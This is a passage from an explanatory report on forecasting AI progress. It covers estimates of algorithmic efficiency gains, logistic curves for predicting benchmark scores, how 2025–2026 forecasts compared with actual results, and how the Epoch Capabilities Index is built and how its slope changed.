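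MIRI studies what it calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an existing model can do. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Catch-up progress can be much faster because developers who are behind can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it copied and used 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation does not help anyone build a model better than the best existing one.

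A forecaster needs the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a small company could train today's best model, and the frontier rate to forecast the best models themselves. Using the catch-up rate for the best models would cause large errors. At 20-fold a year, A rises 8,000-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold at 3-fold a year.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of both regressions, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. The estimates, including their error bars, ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, counting all training compute, was 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

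| Source | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, by regression | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models by loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Rosetta Stone paper | Leading models by combined benchmark score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (range over families) |
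| MIRI | Cheapest model at each benchmark level, 2023–2025 | 20-fold (overall guess) | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Review of the estimates for language models | 10-fold (best guess) | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho still thinks that "several times a year" is about right, partly because different methods agree on it. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's 2020 model GPT-3 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

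The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that three well-known estimates of 3- to 4-fold a year measure different things. One is Ho and colleagues' halving time. Another is based on the price of running models rather than training them, and the essay attributes that trend mainly to distillation.

The third is a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which the essay's author suspects involves double counting. For example, suppose that a company buys more chips, its software then uses only 40 per cent of their capacity instead of 60, and its engineers restore the 60 per cent. Amodei might count the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who also assumes that the new chips run at 60 per cent of capacity would then count the same gain twice. The essay's author admits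 to having no experience in training language models and can only guess at what Amodei included.

### What released models cannot show

Few developers now publish the training compute of their best models, so every method based on released models has a small sample. MIRI's lines often have only a handful of points, and for one capability level the slope implied 30,000-fold progress a year. In a more extreme case from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At a yearly rate, this would be 5^12-fold progress, or about 244 million-fold. A more likely explanation is that xAI had used its compute inefficiently.

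Another gap is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. His review lists estimated gains of 5- to 30-fold for individual post-training techniques, and about 10-fold on some benchmarks for the first reasoning models. Each gain came from a single step, and nobody knows how often such steps will occur.

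The regressions have a further problem, which more models of the same kind would not solve. They assume that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. In fact some are better than others, and the better ones may choose different amounts of compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what this does to Ho and colleagues' estimate. He keeps only the data term of their equation, and adds ε for the amount by which a developer's algorithms are better than the average for their date:

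ln(loss) = ln b − q × ln D − qv × t − q × ε

Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the estimate of q comes out too high because it includes some of the effect of their algorithms. The rate v, which is qv divided by q, then comes out too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, for example because they can already beat their rivals without more, q comes out too low and v too high. Whitfill gives plausible reasons for both cases and does not claim to know which is right.

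Whitfill simulated how a correlation between developers' skill and the size of their datasets would bias the estimate, using Ho and colleagues' actual dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The regression gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation was 0.5 and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ in skill, which Whitfill had to assume.

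One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that train models of different sizes with the same algorithms give a q of about 0.37, and differences in skill cannot bias them. Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. If qv is right and only q is wrong, the published rate is too high by a factor of about nine. This factor applies to the growth rate, so a halving time of eight months would become six years, and A would grow by about 12 per cent a year instead of 2.8-fold. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

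Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two values of q could differ for many reasons. One possible reason is that Ho and colleagues set the floor of the loss to zero, while the experiments allow for a higher one. If the true floor is well above zero, the logarithm of the loss changes little in response to any input, so the regression would underestimate q and qv in the same proportion. Their ratio, which gives the rate, would still be correct. Part of the ninefold gap may therefore have nothing to do with developers' skill.

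### Retraining old designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran controlled experiments to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They first tested the many small improvements made to the Transformer since 2017. In a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they put back the older version of one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and newer schedules for the size of the training steps reduced it by a factor of less than 1.05.

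The separate gains from four of the improvements multiply to a factor of 3.43, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the Model T. Multiplying the gains that researchers report for each invention therefore overstates A.

The change from LSTMs to Transformers mattered much more. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time, while a Transformer relates all the words of a passage to each other directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at eight sizes. To match the loss that the Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To match the lower loss that the Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. The improvements to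 the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

For both designs, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, but the power is larger for the Transformer. The ratio of their compute requirements is therefore also a power of compute, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. The ratio rose from 6.3 to 26 while compute rose 30-fold, so the slope is ln(26/6.3)/ln 30, or about 0.42. Extending the line another six and a half orders of magnitude, to 10^23 FLOP, gives a ratio of about 14,000.

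Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from curves fitted to their training runs and added published estimates for inventions they could not test. At their figure for the largest training runs of 2025, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the total saving relative to an LSTM is 21,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 91 per cent of that saving comes from two changes whose value depends on scale, the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. For 2012 to 2023 they estimate a 6,930-fold saving, or 2.2-fold a year, which is within a factor of about three of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold.

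This result undermines the product A × C. Suppose a developer adopts the Transformer once and afterwards only buys more chips. If the saving over an LSTM grows as C^0.42, effective compute relative to an LSTM grows as C × C^0.42, or C^1.42. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows 4.2-fold a year. Measured A then grows by 4.2^0.42, or 1.8-fold, a year without any new algorithm. If the baseline is an earlier Transformer instead of an LSTM, A does not grow.

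A regression on date attributes this growth to time, because compute rose steadily with time. A forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly, but multiplies it by A extrapolated at the old rate, will overestimate effective compute, because part of that rate came from compute's earlier, faster growth.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence against A × C as conclusive. Ho is more cautious because the LSTM runs stop below 10^17 FLOP and the estimate extrapolates them by about six orders of magnitude, over which the slope could change. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers but have put little effort into doing the same for LSTMs, so better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

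*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* accepts their main argument but points out that the numbers account for nearly all of Ho and colleagues' total even though they leave out the techniques that let models handle long texts, which must have contributed something. It concludes that there must be minor inaccuracies elsewhere.

### Better data as the explanation

Models recently improved without much growth in training compute, and gains that depend on scale cannot explain this. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters have mistaken better training data for better algorithms. He writes from experience in the field and describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes". His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which performs far better than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture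 and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. AI companies also pay experts to write examples, and Millidge estimates the revenue of two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around 1 billion dollars each.

On this view, the measured rate is real but applies only to the tests. Millidge expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure internet forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures. He expects the gains from data to become harder to find, because companies must pay experts to cover one skill after another.

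Ho doubts that better data accounts for all of the progress. Some of the studies he reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data. They cite a large comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, though the claimed gain from the best new one was a factor of 10.

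As a test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, using one public model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The designs ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered selection from the whole web. The researchers trained the combinations with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the change in design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

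Replacing both together cut the compute needed about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44. The separate gains also overstated the combined one in the experiments with Transformer components. The combined rate is well below Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold a year. The period begins after the Transformer was introduced, so the experiment leaves out the largest single gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. It also uses small models, which probably benefit most from careful filtering because they have little spare capacity. But design improvements that matter only at large scale, such as those that keep a huge training run stable, hardly show up at 10^19 FLOP. The experiment also excludes post-training.

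A comparison of costs gives a similar rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* reports that Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about 73 dollars of training, compared with about 43,000 dollars in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay's rough guess is that 6-fold came from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from software that uses the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they give a 40-fold reduction, or 1.7-fold a year. In this division, as in the retraining experiment, more of the progress comes from data than from algorithms.

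If data is the main source, progress in A may not continue at a constant rate. Most of the datasets in the 2019–2025 experiment were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed archive. The experiment did not include synthetic data, which might extend the supply. Automated researchers might also find better selections faster, since testing a dataset mostly means training a model on it and measuring the result.

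## Benchmark scores predicted from compute, release date and human ratings

Studies of algorithmic efficiency measure how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed score, whereas forecasters usually want to predict the score a future model will reach. A score capped at 100 per cent cannot keep rising linearly or exponentially, so forecasters have to choose both a variable to predict from and a curve that flattens out.

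The usual choice is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the predictor, x₀ is its value when the score is 50 per cent, and k sets the steepness. Rearranging gives a straight line:

ln(score/(1 − score)) = k × (x − x₀)

The left side is called the log-odds. Equal steps in x add equal amounts to the log-odds but different numbers of percentage points to the score. A score that starts at 50 per cent rises to 73, 88 and then 95 per cent as the log-odds increase one unit at a time.

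### Training compute as the predictor

Owen (2024) tested this curve in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, using eleven families of language models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. He predicted scores from the logarithm of scaled compute, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently each developer divided it between model size and training data. He backtested the curve by fitting it to smaller models and predicting the scores of models with about ten times more compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

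A single task can stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then improve abruptly. Different tasks do this at different points, so their average improves more smoothly. If the errors on 23 tasks were unrelated, averaging would cut an 18-point error to about 18/√23, or 4 points. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that the tasks share some error, although Owen's 18 points came from a wider set of tasks.

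Ho and colleagues, who had the same difficulty when they built their combined score, cite another of Owen's findings, that scores are especially hard to forecast before a benchmark reaches the steep part of the curve. When every model scores 1 or 2 per cent, many different curves fit the data equally well.

### Six methods compared

Developers now rarely publish training compute, so later forecasters looked for other predictors. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn (2025) compared six methods for predicting the best score that any agent would have at a given date. An agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and use tools.

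Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods of predicting benchmark scores, each starting from either the logarithm of training compute or the release date. Two methods fit a logistic curve directly from the input to the score. The other four combine each input with each of two intermediate measures of general ability. They use a straight line to predict the measure from the input, then a logistic curve to predict the score from the measure.

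One intermediate measure was the Elo rating, which comes from chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The ratings are set so that the probability of model A winning against model B is

1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A model with a 120-point lead wins about two comparisons in three. The scale has no maximum, so a rating can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate.

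The other was the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. This component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. Earlier work had found that it captured about 80 per cent of that variation. The ECI is a later intermediate measure with a similar purpose.

Both measures assume that one number can summarise a model's abilities. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component captured 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. The last period contained only four models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Krakauer also warns that the high figures partly reflect improvement over time, because later models do better than early ones at everything.

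Human ratings track ability less closely than combined benchmark scores do. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a capability index from benchmarks. Across 504 models, the index has a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI, a combined benchmark score. Across 69 models, it has a correlation of 0.70 with LMArena rank, which is based on human ratings.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating, because it was competitive in the backtest and because release dates and ratings are public for most leading models. The backtest used question-and-answer tests rather than agent tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

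The chosen method also has the same mathematical form as the simplest one. If the rating rises in a straight line, R = a + b × t, then

ln(score/(1 − score)) = k × (a + b × t − R₀) = kb × t + k × (a − R₀)

where R₀ is the rating at which the score is 50 per cent. This is a logistic curve in the date t, just like the direct method. The difference is in the data. Pimpale and colleagues had SWE-bench results for only 17 models in their simple scaffold, but many more models have ratings, so they could estimate b, the yearly rise in ratings, from a larger sample. In return, they had to assume that the relation between rating and score would be the same for future models.

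### One prediction worked by hand

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub that human engineers have checked. In this example, the top rating is 1,350 at the start of 2025 and rises by 120 points a year, R₀ is 1,345, and k is 0.015 per rating point. These values are illustrative, but they roughly reproduce what Pimpale and colleagues forecast for the best agents.

1. The predicted rating for the start of 2026 is 1,350 + 120 = 1,470.
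2. The log-odds are 0.015 × (1,470 − 1,345) = 1.875.
3. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−1.875)), or about 87 per cent.

For the start of 2025 the same curve gives 52 per cent.

The log-odds rise by 0.015 × 120 = 1.8 a year, so going from 87 to 90 per cent takes about two months, from 90 to 95 another five, and from 95 to 99 another eleven. Near the top of the curve, a forecaster who misjudges the score by a few points can therefore be wrong by most of a year about when agents will pass a threshold.

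The position of the ceiling matters even more. If a tenth of the problems are faulty, so that no agent can score above 90 per cent, the right curve is 0.9 times a logistic curve. Like the first curve, it can be fitted to scores of 15 per cent at the start of 2024 and 52 per cent at the start of 2025. The two curves never differ by more than about half a point between those dates, so the data could not show which is right. For the start of 2026, however, the first gives 87 per cent and the second 81.

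The same doubt arises with real data. Krakauer fitted three types of curve to the record scores on five benchmarks, with only seven to ten points for each. A logistic curve fitted best for two general knowledge and science tests, with ceilings of 94 and 92 per cent. A straight line fitted best for two mathematics tests. A lopsided S-curve fitted best for a coding test, but with an impossible ceiling of 104 per cent.

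### Forecasts for January 2026 and the scores reached

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the weaknesses of AI forecasting. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues have now resolved. At about the time those forecasts were made, 421 people answered similar questions in an AI Digest survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median answers with the results.

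Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort that goes into getting the best performance from a model. Low elicitation means a simple scaffold, and high elicitation means the best publicly reported setup. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they covered Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. A RE-Bench score of 0 corresponds to the starting code and 1 to the level of human experts.

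| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The actual scores come from strong setups, so they test only the high-elicitation forecasts. This makes the RE-Bench comparison unfair, because Pimpale and colleagues had too little data to make a high-elicitation forecast for it. They expected agents to reach expert level around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level in 2025 with a score of 1.13, although the score covers only five of the seven tasks. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model's gains were concentrated in two tasks, and its overall score was still well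 below the company's alert threshold.

On SWE-bench Verified the forecast was 6 points too high. The best score was Claude Opus 4.5's, an average of five runs by Anthropic. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90 per cent. It doubted that faulty problems had capped scores at 80, since separate analyses put the share of faulty problems at 5 to 10 per cent and the many models it had tested had, between them, solved 87 per cent of the set. But a ceiling above 80 can still hold scores near 80. In the example above, a ceiling of 90 per cent flattens the curve enough to give a score of 81. The published error rates are therefore large enough to explain the miss, though this does not prove that the ceiling caused it.

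The link between rating and score was also weak. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led LMArena in November 2025 with a rating of 1501. From that rating, the illustrative curve predicts 91 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored 76.2 per cent in Anthropic's comparison, behind Claude Opus 4.5. Voters who compare chat answers learn little about how well a model can repair a large program. Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified fitted their combined benchmark score badly too. Claude models did better than predicted and some Gemini models did worse, which suggests that developers specialise.

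The Cybench forecast, by contrast, was 16 points too low. In log-odds, this error was nearly twice as large as the one on SWE-bench. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that their low and high forecasts for Cybench were close together, and suggested that few people had yet tried to optimise agents for it. If so, the "best" setups in their data were well below what the models could do. They had also warned that the forecasts might be too conservative because nearly all their data came from models that did not use extra compute while answering.

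Chance may also have mattered, because a record score depends on a single release. The forecast for Cybench was 66 per cent. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60 per cent of the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months later, solved 82 per cent.

The survey medians for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were within 4 points of the formula's forecasts and missed in the same directions. The curve alone cannot explain these errors, since the respondents could use any method and made similar ones. Epoch AI read the reasons that some respondents gave. On Cybench, many of them had not extrapolated the trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm the public. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected a quick rise to about 90 per cent because scores were already on the steep part of the S-curve.

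### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Human forecasters made larger errors in the following year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own predictions and those of several other groups against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

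Todd's clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. On a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, he predicted that the best score would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than those of most other panel members.

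Todd gives two reasons. First, progress had accelerated in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he had thought in percentage points, although at the bottom of the curve a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20. In log-odds, the first step adds 0.71 and the second 0.81, while a rise from 10 to 12 per cent adds only 0.20.

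These are errors of judgement, but a formula would not have removed the need for judgement. Take a logistic curve in the date, with the 40.7 per cent reached at the end of 2025 as one point and a score from the end of 2024 as the other, and extend it to September 2026. The forecast depends on which 2024 score the forecaster uses:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
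| 2%, the record before OpenAI's o3 model | 91% |
| 18.7%, o3 as measured by Epoch AI | 61% |
| 25%, o3 as reported by OpenAI | 54% |

The first row comes closest to the actual 94 per cent, but a forecaster would have had no good reason to ignore o3. All three rows use the result from the end of 2025, which Todd did not have. They still show that forecasters using the same predictor and curve could have differed by 37 points because of one starting value.

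Forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right, though partly by luck. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30 per cent below the final value, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 per cent above it. Epoch AI's reviewer had himself expected more than 50 per cent, which he blames partly on making too much of o3's jump.

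The survey's respondents were also fairly well calibrated on benchmarks. Between 70 and 87 per cent of their 80 per cent intervals contained the true value, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 58 per cent for the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast for that revenue at the end of 2025 was 16 billion dollars, and the actual figure was 30.4 billion.

Benchmark curves were even less useful for predicting when AI would solve open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had expected FrontierMath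 to saturate more slowly and the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new to be wider.

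## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its change of slope

A forecaster who extrapolates a single benchmark has to start again when it saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's current overview, into one series with no maximum. The best score has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, which makes the index easy to extrapolate. But the slope depends on how the forecaster divides up the data, and the unit depends on a modelling assumption.

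### How the index is built

The statistical model resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues described it in the Rosetta Stone paper, whose efficiency estimates appeared above. Each AI model has a single ability, θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, a, which measures how steeply scores rise with ability. The expected score follows the logistic curve of the previous section, with ability as the predictor:

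score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A benchmark with a shallow slope separates models over a wider range of ability than one with a steep slope.

Nobody observes any of these quantities except the scores. A computer therefore searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose that three models have these scores:

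| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 model | 50% | not tested |
| 2024 model | 88% | 27% |
| 2026 model | not tested | 73% |

Let both benchmarks have a slope of 1, so ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds of the score. The 2022 model's ability equals the old benchmark's difficulty. The 2024 model is 2 units above the old benchmark and 1 unit below the new one, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. The 2026 model is 1 unit above the new benchmark and therefore 4 units above the 2022 model.

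The estimated gap between models depends on the benchmarks' slopes. If the new benchmark had a slope of 2, the 2024 model would be only half a unit below its difficulty and the 2026 model half a unit above, so the gap between the 2022 and 2026 models would be 3 units instead of 4. Estimating a benchmark's slope requires several models that took it and whose abilities are known from other tests, and new benchmarks have few such models.

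Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and added a small penalty on large values to limit extreme estimates where there is little data.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit, so the modeller has to choose them. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The Rosetta Stone paper set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The paper had placed these models at 1.81 and 2.65, so one of its units is about 24 index points. Its estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year is therefore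 equivalent to about 13 index points a year.

Because the fit uses all the data at once, new results also change the scores of old models. Epoch AI's table from late 2025 had Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2, by 152.9 to 152.0. In the table from September 2026, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 151.7.

### Two accounts of the trend

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* divided the scores by date. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90 per cent. In September 2026, Epoch AI divided the scores by type of model instead. It fitted separate lines to the models that had set a record for their type, and found slopes of 6 points a year for the ten non-reasoning models and 14 for the thirteen reasoning models.

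In the earlier account, which divides models by release date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 belong to the fast period because they came out after April 2024. In the later account, they belong to the slow group because they are not reasoning models. The later account also starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, while the earlier one used older models as well.

Using separate lines for reasoning models and other models also separates a jump from the change of slope. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for the others was at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. A continuous line that bends in April 2024 has to include this gap as a gradual rise, which makes its later part steeper.

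The effect of these choices is visible in slopes calculated from just two models at a time, using the September 2026 scores:

| From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 11.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 11.2 |
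| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 16.1 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 14.9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 13.4 |

The slope of 6 for non-reasoning models combines a year of almost no progress with the ten months of fast progress that followed. This suggests that some of the acceleration began in the spring of 2024, before any reasoning model was available. The evidence is weak, because the 90 per cent interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, progress in the first year was about as fast as the slope for the whole group.

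Forecasts depend most on whether the forecaster treats the old rate as relevant at all. Over three years, a slope of 16.1 points per year gives only 8 points more than a slope of 13.4, or about seven months of progress. A slope of 6 gives 22 points less than a slope of 13.4.

### A slope worked by hand

Anyone can make a forecast from the published scores. OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, scored 142.67, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.48.

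1. The score rose by 162.48 − 142.67 = 19.81 points.
2. The releases were 539 days apart, or 1.476 years, so the slope is 19.81/1.476 = 13.4 points a year.
3. From 9 June to 9 November 2026 is 153 days, or 0.419 years. At 13.4 points a year the score rises by another 5.6 points, to 168.1.

Epoch AI's regression, which uses all thirteen reasoning models, gives almost the same value for that week. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an actual record of 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169, so it was close to the line, and Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above it. The line would not have reached 174 until April 2027.

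A miss of this size is unusual but not extraordinary. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction interval for 12 November, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Epoch AI changed its calculation method between fitting the line and scoring the new models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

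A forecast made a year earlier did slightly worse. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to about 4.4 units in October 2028. On the index's scale, their line passes through about 167 in November 2026, 7 points too low.

One release can also change the slope considerably. The slope from o1 is 13.4 with Fable 5 as the end point and 16.5 with Fable 5.2. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. METR's review of acceleration at Anthropic reports faster growth inside the company since October 2025, which is separate evidence for a second change of slope.

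### The test on four metrics

The index's slope could have changed by chance, or only because of how the index works. Epoch AI's April 2026 test, mentioned in the first section, addresses both possibilities. Its four metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability built from several benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

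Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola. The others were a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one bend, and several curves that bend upwards gradually. To backtest the curves on the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each one to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added one model at a time to the data, repeating the fits and predictions, until it had used all the data. It ranked the curves by their average error over the following six months. To check that the ranking did not depend on one model, it also left out data points in turn and recorded which curves could rank first.

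The pair of lines did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these metrics, reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual metrics. The pair of lines implies steady progress from now on, while these curves imply that progress will keep getting faster, so the test is much better evidence that progress sped up than of its future rate.

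On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, which is too short to detect a modest change of slope.

If the explanation from training is right, the acceleration is narrower than the index suggests. The other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so it is easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check, such as writing or management.

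### Whether the intervals mean anything

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. A change of slope would then indicate faster or slower progress. The zero and unit are arbitrary, but changing them would not affect this claim, because a rate of 14 points a year would still be 2.3 times a rate of 6 points a year. The objection to the claim is that the spacing of the scores is also arbitrary.

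The spacing comes from the logistic curve. Let u = e^θ be a new measure of ability and v = e^d a new measure of difficulty. Substituting them into the equation gives

score = u^a/(u^a + v^a)

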